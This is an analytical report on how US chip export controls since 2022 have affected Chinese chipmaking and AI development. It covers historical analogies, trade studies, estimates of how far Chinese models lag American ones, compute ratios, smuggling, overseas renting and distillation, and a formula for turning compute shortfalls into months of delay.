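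French mill owners had a great advantage over today's Chinese chipmakers because they had obtained British spinning machines and mechanics years earlier, despite British laws against exporting either. The blockade therefore removed their competitors without cutting off the technology. In the numerical example, this would mean losing almost none of the 6 points from abroad. Chinese chipmakers have lost competitors too, but the governments whose restrictions removed those competitors also try to deny them the machines they would need to take full advantage.

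Spinners also gained at the expense of weavers, who had to buy yarn from them after cheaper British yarn disappeared. Chinese AI developers are in the weavers' position. Chip controls could help China's chipmakers while making its AI developers worse off for many years, so the controls might speed up China's chip development and still delay its AI development.

### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in strong magnets, lighting and electronics. China mined and refined nearly all of them in 2010, when it tightened its export limits after a territorial dispute with Japan. Prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level. They stayed high for about five years, until China lost a case at the World Trade Organization and relaxed the limits.

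Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied the industries that had depended on these metals. They worked out how much of each metal an industry needed and how hard the metal would be to replace, then compared the most and least exposed industries before and after 2010. They also used a language model to identify patents worldwide for inventions that improved the use of rare earths.

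Outside China, patents for using less of the metals, or none, rose faster than patenting in general. Exports from exposed industries also grew faster. An industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had export growth about 0.35 percentage points a year higher in 2010–2018 than in 2002–2009, relative to other industries. Over eight years, that compounds to exports about 3% larger. Similar industries inside China, where the metals were still plentiful, had no such gain.

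The restrictions clearly induced innovation abroad, but whether they backfired depends on what they are compared with. Some foreign industries grew relative to others, possibly at the others' expense. In the economic model that Alfaro and colleagues fitted to the data, innovation offsets almost all the harm that other countries' economies would suffer if technology were fixed, and China still ends up with a modest gain. So the foreign response greatly weakened the restrictions, but it did not leave the targeted countries better off overall than they would have been with open trade.

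The result may not carry over to chips. The obvious parallel to a motor that needs less rare earth is an algorithm that needs less compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became famous in January 2025 for a model that came close to a leading American one with much less computing power. But Chinese carmakers had little reason to copy a motor designed to save a metal they could buy cheaply, whereas American AI developers want every efficiency gain. When a Chinese company publishes a method that halves the compute needed for a task, an American rival with ten times as many chips can use it on all of them. Scarcity can therefore produce good ideas in China without helping China catch up.

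Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, told the national security news site The Cipher Brief that frontier developers need both efficiency and raw compute, so one cannot substitute for the other.

Rare earths are also easier to produce at home than advanced chips. Countries other than China have ore, and the chemistry for refining it is old. A factory for advanced chips needs machines that only a few companies can build, and those companies keep improving them. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) argues that semiconductor controls will outlast China's leverage over rare earths, and this difference is one reason to think that is right.

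### Companies hit by American controls

Studies of the American controls have mostly measured trade and profits. Matteo Crosignani of the New York Fed and his co-authors followed American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to end those relationships, and the suppliers' profits, employment and stock market value fell. A 2024 version of the study put the total loss in market value at about $130 billion. The Chinese companies rearranged their supply chains.

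Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* cites this study in arguing that the controls will cripple American makers of chipmaking equipment. If lower profits lead American companies to do less research, America's lead could shrink even if China gets no faster. That would be a drawback of the policy, but not backfiring in the sense used here, because China would still reach a given capability later than it would with continued access.

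Business groups also say that blocking many of these sales achieves nothing. In an August survey by the US-China Business Council, reported in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), 82% of companies waiting for export licenses said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The figure is probably high, because these companies want their licenses. It also covers many ordinary products that China can easily buy elsewhere, so it is weak evidence about the effect of banning the best AI chips.

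*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research center, shows in more detail what China could still buy. It matches four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023 with monthly trade records for 32 types of semiconductor products, then compares exports of controlled products to China with exports of other products and exports to other countries.

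American chip exports to China fell by about 21%, roughly what an export tax of 4% to 7% would have caused, although the estimate is only weakly statistically significant. American exports of chipmaking equipment showed no clear change. Other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, with increases of 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. Taiwan, whose chip industry is closely tied to America's, was the only other supplier whose exports fell.

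These results resemble the last row of the numerical example. The controls made foreign chips harder to buy, which sent customers to Chinese chipmakers, while those chipmakers bought more foreign equipment than before. The conditions for the controls to backfire were therefore in place, at least for ordinary chips. China's share of world chip production also rose sharply in 2023, but Bonnet and colleagues think this was probably because factories planned years earlier had started up.

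Chinese companies may have bought much of the new equipment to stockpile it, since they knew that Washington was pressing the Netherlands and Japan to impose their own controls. The trade categories also combine machines for ordinary chips with machines for advanced ones. China could never buy the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the finest circuits, and no quantity of older equipment fully replaces them. Electronics360, an engineering news site, reports that the research firm TrendForce still considers China's advanced production significantly held back by equipment controls and expects steady improvement over five years without a sudden leap.

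Bonnet and colleagues also mention a study that bears more directly on whether controls backfire. It found that Chinese companies that had relied on American imports innovated more after controls hit them, while the American suppliers of the restricted products innovated less. This fits the backfire theory well, but companies can file many patents while reinventing something they used to buy, and those extra patents are a sign of the harm done by being cut off.

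### The news of September 2026

In September 2026 several news sites, including TechRadar in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reported that American controls had helped China remove the weak points in its technology supply. The claim came from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, by way of the *South China Morning Post*. Morgan Stanley had sorted 229 companies that went public between 2022 and 2026 on the Star Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. About one in five of those that listed in 2026 worked on a "chokepoint", a technology for which China depends on foreigners, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022.

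That is useful information about where Chinese investors put their money, but it can't support the headline. A company can persuade investors to buy its shares before it makes anything as good as the foreign product it hopes to replace. The count doesn't measure product quality, and it can't show whether the share of such companies would also have risen if China had kept its access to American technology.

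There are other explanations for the increase. Deloitte's *1H 2026 review and outlook of the Chinese mainland and Hong Kong* (2026) expected reforms and faster reviews on the Star Market to bring in more companies of this kind. Worldwide demand for AI chips has also made chip companies attractive everywhere. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, credits both that demand and the national push for self-reliance. Companies also tend to go public years after they are founded, so some of those listed in 2026 probably predate the 2022 controls.

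The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. TechRadar says Morgan Stanley identified 21 chokepoint companies in 2026. If they were a fifth of that year's listings, the Star Market would have had about 105 listings. KPMG (2026) counted no more than 36 on any mainland Chinese board in the first half of the year. The figure of 21 is about 9% of 229, so it may be the total for all five years.

Chokepoint companies can make up a larger share of new listings without more of them going public. The Star Market had around 120 new listings in 2022, so just under a tenth would be about eleven. It had at most 36 in the first half of 2026, so a fifth would be at most about seven. On these figures, chokepoint companies may be going public at much the same pace as before, while fewer companies of other kinds are listing.

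### Self-reliance before the controls

China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), its government issued a national semiconductor policy in 2014 and set up an investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, which spent about $20 billion in its first phase. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, aimed for Chinese-made chips to supply 70% of the domestic market by 2025. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favors controls, uses this history to argue that President Xi Jinping's drive for self-reliance would have continued even without the controls.

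An older example that critics often cite has a similar timing problem. An essay from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, says the American embargo of 1950 pushed China toward the Soviet Union, which then supplied 156 major industrial projects. But the two countries had signed their alliance in February 1950, months before the Korean War and the near-total embargo that followed it. The embargo may still have deepened China's dependence on Moscow.

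The controls may have added to China's push for domestic chips, even though its chip policy began earlier. Before 2018, the government could pay for factories but could not make many private companies want the chips they produced. Chinese phone makers and cloud companies competed with rivals that used the best foreign chips, so they had good reason to use them too. China missed its 70% target by a wide margin.

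Chinese companies' calculation changed when Washington showed that it would cut them off from American technology. In 2018 it banned sales to the telecommunications company ZTE, which nearly collapsed, and in 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei, a much larger company. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says controls won support for replacing American technology from Chinese companies and other groups that had been less committed to it. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* goes further, arguing that the controls convinced them they had no other option.

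So the controls probably brought Chinese chipmakers private customers that state money had failed to win, though how many is unclear. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* lists fear of new controls as one reason Chinese companies buy older types of domestic chips, along with government pressure and improving quality. It also quotes a TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. That share is partly a result of keeping foreign chips out. If imports fall from 1.5 million chips to 500,000 and Chinese companies still sell 500,000, the domestic share doubles from a quarter to a half.

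State spending is also hard to interpret. The Big Fund's second phase, in 2019, was about $28 billion, and its third, in 2024, was about $47 billion. The increase could be a reaction to American pressure, but it could also reflect an existing commitment to building a very expensive industry.

Continued access might have helped China too. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* draws a comparison with solar panels and electric cars, where Chinese companies rose to the top without anyone cutting them off. Tesla's business in China helped its Chinese suppliers become larger and more sophisticated, and they now also sell to its competitors. Many of the workers Tesla trained there have moved to Chinese companies. If China had kept free access to foreign chip technology, it might have learned from it in the same way, so a fair test of whether the restrictions backfired has to include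 that learning.

Ending the controls now would probably not end China's search for substitutes. When the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Beijing discouraged state-linked companies from using it, according to The Cipher Brief. Because Washington has cut companies off before, China has reason to keep building its own supply whatever the current rules are. Any one new restriction may therefore add fairly little to that effort, while still depriving China of useful chips or machines.

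None of these studies can establish whether the controls will speed up or delay China's development of a complete chip industry of its own. They could plausibly speed it up by a few years if equipment keeps getting through, or delay it by about as long if it doesn't. Even if they speed it up, Chinese AI developers would have less compute at first. Suppose the controls bring Chinese self-sufficiency forward from 2038 to 2034, and that by 2032 Chinese factories make as much computing power as China would otherwise have made and imported. Until 2032, Chinese developers would have less compute than they would have had without the controls. This would probably delay a dangerous capability they could otherwise have reached in 2029, but they might reach one otherwise due in 2036 early.

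## What chip controls have done to Chinese AI since 2022

For four years, American export controls have left Chinese AI companies with much less compute than their American rivals, yet China's best models are only about four to eight months behind. The controls have set back Chinese chipmaking far more, probably by several years. AI developers short of chips could rent them abroad or train on the outputs of American models, but China's chipmakers had no good substitute for the machines they could not buy.

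### The rules from 2018 to 2026

The United States targeted China's chipmaking before it targeted China's AI. In 2018 American officials began urging the Netherlands to block the sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The historian Chris Miller writes in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019 and probably bought many more.

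In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rule covered chips above certain levels of processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia lowered the interconnect speed of its two best chips and sold the slower versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. The department banned those too in October 2023, after Chinese companies had been buying them for about a year. DeepSeek had enough H800s to train the model behind its January 2025 success.

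CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warning Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around a cutoff again, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia did design another chip around the cutoff, the H20, and sold it in China until 2025. The H20 has about a seventh of the processing power of the H100, the chip American companies were using at the time, but its fast memory makes it good at running finished models.

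Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar rules on chipmaking machines in 2023. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data.

The Trump administration then changed course several times. It stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. Huang argued that America was better off with China depending on American chips, according to Phenomenal World (2025). In December Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Supporters of the sales dismissed both chips as a generation or more out of date, Asia Society notes. Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, stayed off limits, but David Feith of the Hudson Institute complained that policy on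 advanced chips had become less clear.

The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*, report that data centers outside the United States now need an American license to supply Chinese clients with significant computing power. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the rule also requires licenses for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips are likely to leak to China, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Days later the Commerce Department blacklisted seven firms in the region, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

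Chinese companies have never spent long under one set of rules. For most of the four years since 2022, they could legally buy some good Nvidia chips and rent better ones, so the record is mainly evidence about the effects of weak controls.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure China's lag by testing a Chinese model, finding the first American model that did equally well, and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. Every model to lead that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

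China's measured lag can depend heavily on which models one compares. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's Qwen3 overtook o4-mini that July, a lag of three months. But DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, scored 144.6, still below o3's 146.8, which makes the lag more than seven months. Epoch's margins of error are plus or minus two or three points for most of these models, so even the ranking is uncertain.

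The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its own tests in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it. In cyberattack skills it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

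CAISI combines its results using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model at the same time. This allows models tested on somewhat different tasks to be compared on one scale. A model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the other's odds of solving a given task.

GLM-5.2 did much better on public tests than on one that CAISI had kept private. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, it scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On the private test, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private test it was well below Opus 4.6. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so measurements that rely on them probably make Chinese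 models look closer to American ones than they are.

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and several commentators declared the gap closed or nearly closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) compared the model with CAISI's spring estimate of an eight-month US lead and suggested that the lead had collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, more cautiously estimated that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

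Moonshot's own figures don't show that it had caught up. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then the best American model, on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The British and American governments also jointly assessed the model's cyber skills (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations summarized their finding in a CFR interview as a lag closer to six months.

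| Chinese models | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Index of many benchmarks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | US government tests |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber skills | US government tests |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 to 5 months | One analyst's judgment |
| Kimi K3, cyber skills only | About 6 months | British and American government tests |

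The gap seems to be narrowing. The best open models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI gives an average of four months for open models since January 2026.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at around 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are a poor guide to how many months Chinese models lag. On one high-school mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so the gap is 1.4 points and a better American model cannot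 widen it. The average gap across a set of tests that includes many like this one will shrink even if the lag in months stays the same.

All of these measurements also leave out unreleased models. They understate the American lead when American developers hold back their best models for a few months, and overstate it when Chinese developers do the same. A Chinese lag of four to eight months in mid-2026 is a fair reading of the evidence for public models.

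### How much less compute China has

Chinese companies have far less compute than that lag would suggest. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI spent even more.

In December 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group calculated the ratio of all the AI compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies keep renting compute, but only through American cloud providers. In the other, it strictly enforces the rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses, which would raise the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027.

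| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would halve China's compute relative to America's within about a year. The reduction would have to come largely from closing routes that earlier rules left open, because Chinese companies already could not legally import the best chips.

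The compute gap in 2030 depends as much on Chinese factories as on American policy. Strict enforcement would widen it from 5 times to 17 if Chinese chip output grows slowly, but only from 3 times to 5 if output grows quickly. Critics of the controls predict that strict enforcement would itself push China to expand output quickly. If they are right, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times, the same as under looser enforcement with slow Chinese growth. China would still have much less compute in 2027 than under the looser policy.

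Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will probably produce a policy between the two.

National totals are also a crude guide to what any one developer can do, because they include chips used to recommend videos and chips that sit idle. Media reports cited by AI Frontiers suggested in 2025 that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused. Many belonged to state-owned companies that ran their data centers badly. Chris Miller suggests the controls may have encouraged this waste by convincing state firms that buying AI chips was politically wise, though he calls the evidence weak.

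### Chips made in China

The controls on chipmaking machines have probably done more than the controls on chips. Chris Miller thinks that without the machine controls, SMIC would have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. He thinks the Chinese government would have spent heavily to get it there and that Western companies, expecting lower profits, would have invested less.

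SMIC has to make chips for Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, on older machines that print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass costs money and adds another chance of a defect. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's best AI chips (the share that work) had risen from about 20% to almost 40% in a year, so more than half still failed.

Output was also low. The Commerce Department told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. By comparison, China legally imported about a million Nvidia chips in 2024. Huawei also obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through a shell company before the scheme ended that year. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei's largest supplier was that shell company, ahead of any factory in China.

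Another figure makes Chinese industry look stronger. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that China met 41% of its own demand for AI chips in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2020. That share is hard to reconcile with 200,000 Huawei chips unless it includes weaker chips from smaller companies and chips that Huawei built from its stock of TSMC parts. Shutting out foreign chips also raises the domestic share.

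Memory may be as large an obstacle as processors. In mid-2025 Chinese companies were still buying or smuggling most of the high-bandwidth memory that went into Huawei's AI chips. The leading Chinese memory maker, CXMT, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines or several other tools that would help it make such memory efficiently. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next chips would use memory it had designed itself. But designing memory is easier than making millions of stacks of it, so it is still unclear how soon the shortage will end.

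China is also trying to build the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines it cannot buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen, some of them formerly at ASML, had completed a prototype. It generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, SMIC will begin using such machines about eleven years after it would have received one from ASML. This comparison slightly overstates what the controls achieved, because they also led China to start building its own machines sooner.

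Demand for SMIC's chips is now well ahead of supply. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues says that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that customers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. A new American restriction can send more customers to SMIC, but SMIC can't serve many of them until it has built and equipped more factories.

Software also holds Chinese chips back. Nvidia's programming tools have had nearly twenty years of use, while those for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, and to train on Chinese chips at a higher cost when they can't get Western ones.

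### Smuggling, renting and distillation

Smugglers usually order servers through a company in a third country, which then ships them to China. Nobody knows how many arrive, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had entered China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. China imported a million chips legally, but most of them were weak. If the smuggled chips were as powerful as H100s, 140,000 of them had almost as much processing power as all the legal imports combined. The US Congress has been considering a bill that would make companies verify where their chips are, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

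Renting was simpler, and until November 2026 it was mostly legal. The older rules restricted shipping chips to China, so a company in Beijing could still use the same chips remotely in Malaysia. The New York Times reported that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centers supply about 30% of Chinese companies' AI compute. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, had expected this rented compute to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The new rule may therefore matter more for preventing that growth in 2027 than for reducing the compute Chinese companies rent now.

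Distillation needs far fewer chips, because a developer can get part of the benefit of an expensive training run by querying someone else's model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the weak results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in cyber skills support the charge. That would make sense if Anthropic's safeguards kept its model from answering many cyber questions, but a company that prioritized other skills would get similar results.

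No study shows how many months each of these has taken off the lag. Distillation may well have taken off the most, together with the related practice of adopting methods that American companies discovered first. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, its best model of 2025, with roughly a sixteenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Moonshot's model came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 145 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Better methods, learning from stronger models, or both must explain how it scored nearly as high with so much less compute, since a few extra smuggled or rented chips cannot.

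AI Futures Project estimates that China would need a year to close a lead of four to eight months. This supports the same conclusion, because it implies that Chinese developers would progress at only a third to two-thirds of their usual speed without new American work to learn from.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, draw the practical conclusion. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that rest on domestic compute, talent and data and those derived from the United States through distillation, smuggling, espionage and similar routes. For anyone who wants American companies to slow down, what matters is how fast China would move on the first kind alone. They single out distillation because it is plausibly important and also relatively easy to fix.

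Chips and distillation are partly substitutes. A company that can no longer distill needs more compute to discover the same things itself, so restricting both should slow it by more than the sum of the separate effects.

### What Chinese companies and Beijing have done

Chinese executives have complained about access to chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." The complaints became more specific after the November rule. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors on November 18 that the company might need longer to develop a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company could scale back its long-term target for expanding data centers.

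These two executives were warning investors about the future, which tends to cost a company money, so they are easier to believe than executives who blame outsiders for disappointing results. The actions of lenders and suppliers also support their warnings. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that was going to serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and at least two server makers suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia.

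Smaller companies are more exposed to chip controls than Alibaba or Tencent, which have their own data centers in China. Moonshot rents its compute and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). People familiar with the company told Reuters that it normally releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to reach a year or more if it loses all foreign compute. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive in mid-2027.

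If the rule doubled the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve, the company's average lag behind the American frontier would grow from seven months to ten. This assumes that each new model equals the American frontier of four months earlier. The lag would then grow from four months to ten between releases on the six-month schedule, and from four to sixteen on the twelve-month schedule. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller if other Chinese companies released good models in between, and larger if Moonshot's new models were also worse.

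Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the rental rule could now delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect in the second half of November, so it is very unlikely to have caused the original delay. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

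Beijing has caused some of the shortage. In January 2026 the Chinese government told customs agents to block H200 imports and told companies not to buy the chip unless they had to. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in April that this was why Nvidia had not sold any to China. In early November Reuters reported that Beijing was holding back approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, although it had some US licenses.

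An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so those 600,000 chips equal more than half the compute that Chinese companies were expected to be renting abroad at the end of the year. The Chinese government would presumably have let them in if it thought it was in a close race to superintelligence, but it seems to care more about giving its own chipmakers customers.

### How much of the lag the controls caused

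One argument that the controls have done little to Chinese models is that Chinese developers were already behind in 2023, when they could still buy chips nearly as good as Nvidia's best, so something else must have caused the lag. The lag has since shrunk, even though American companies have built far larger data centers. Chris Miller concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, and the British and Epoch figures for 2026 fit his conclusion. Chatham House expects export controls alone to largely fail at slowing Chinese AI, for reasons beyond smuggling. After DeepSeek's success, Brookings (2025) suggested that scarcity might even be speeding China up, but nobody has shown that Chinese models would have been worse with more chips.

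Any follower will also be a few months behind for reasons unrelated to hardware. It has to see what the leader has done, work out how, and train its own model. If that takes three or four months even with unlimited chips, it accounts for half or more of the current lag.

Defenders of the controls can reasonably reply that the lag shrank while Chinese companies were renting more computing power overseas and learning to distill. If those routes had been closed, the controls might have widened the lag considerably. China also has excellent engineers and builds power plants faster than the United States, so with equal access to chips its companies might be level by now, or ahead. In that case the controls have set them back by at least the full length of the lag.

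The controls have also had effects that benchmarks don't measure. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after its R1 model became popular in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. The chip shortage has also kept Chinese companies from selling much AI compute abroad. Chris Miller points out that newer models do more of their computation while answering a question, so each use takes more compute. If that continues, Chinese companies may be able to build models close to the frontier but unable to run them at scale. That would also slow their research, since developers increasingly use large numbers of AI agents to do it.

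By mid-2026 the controls had probably delayed China's best models by zero to six months. The lower half of that range is more likely, because those models would lag somewhat even without the controls and the actual lag has been shrinking. The controls have probably delayed China's most advanced chipmaking by at least five years, judging by the gap between when SMIC would otherwise have had its first extreme ultraviolet machine and when China may have its own.

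The November rule and the safeguards against distillation should make the effect of chip controls easier to see, although it will be hard to tell how much each contributed. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Washington and the American AI companies simultaneously restricting the methods Chinese developers have relied on. If Chinese models are still only four to eight months behind at the end of 2027, with little rented compute and little distillation, chips matter less to a follower than most supporters of the controls believe. If they are more than a year behind, the earlier controls achieved little mainly because Chinese developers got around them.

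## Turning a compute shortage into months of delay

A developer that loses half its compute eventually makes up the loss as its remaining compute grows and its methods improve, so it does not need twice as long to reach a given capability. A short formula gives a first estimate of the delay based on how fast both were growing. With current estimates of those growth rates, halving a developer's compute delays it by between six weeks and five months.

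### The formula

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. Researchers therefore often use "effective compute", the compute used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. If the methods become three times as efficient, effective compute triples even if the developer adds no chips.

Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor h each year and algorithmic progress makes its methods more efficient by a factor a. Its effective compute then grows by a factor of h × a each year. A restriction now divides its compute by k but leaves both growth rates alone. The developer reaches every later capability d years late, where d is the time that growth needs to make up a factor of k:

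(h × a)^d = k

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the delay:

d = ln k / (ln h + ln a)

If h = 2 and a = 3, for example, effective compute grows sixfold a year. Halving the developer's compute then delays the developer by 0.69 / 1.79 = 0.39 years, or about five months. A twelvefold shortage delays it by 2.48 / 1.79 = 1.39 years, or about seventeen months.

Rhodium Group estimates that under strict enforcement, America would have twelve times as much compute as China in 2027. The seventeen months would be China's total lag behind America, and strict enforcement would cause only part of it. Strict enforcement would roughly halve China's compute compared with looser rules, which by this formula would delay China by about five months.

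Because the relationship is logarithmic, each further halving of compute adds the same five months of delay, so even small leaks can shorten the delay considerably. At these rates, a blockade that cuts a country's compute by 90% delays it by about 15 months. Raising the cut to 99% roughly doubles the delay, to about 31 months.

### A one-time cut and slower growth

A one-time cut delays every later capability by the same amount. If the restriction instead slows the growth of compute, capabilities that were further away are delayed longer. When yearly compute growth falls from h to g, a capability that was T years away arrives after T × (ln h + ln a) / (ln g + ln a) years. The table uses the same illustrative rates as before.

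| Capability would have arrived in | Delay if compute halves once | Delay if compute growth falls from 2 to 1.5 times a year | Delay if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 3 years | 5 months | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 5 years | 5 months | 11 months | 3.2 years |

Denying a country finished chips is closer to the one-time cut, provided it can still build chip factories. Denying it the machines for those factories slows the growth of its computing power. That policy may look weak for the first year or two but matter far more by the fifth.

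The evaluation group METR has published a similar comparison. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extrapolated this measure to the point where AI can do software tasks that take people a month. AI would reach that point 0.6 years later if time horizons suddenly halved, and 4.8 years later if they took twice as long to double.

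### Current growth rates

Actual growth has been faster than in the illustration. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year, and the leading companies have grown faster by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that these companies may hold a much larger part of the world's supply within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on chip production. A reasonable range for h is therefore 2.5 to 5. For a developer on a fixed budget, h would be only about 1.5, because the chip performance a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year.

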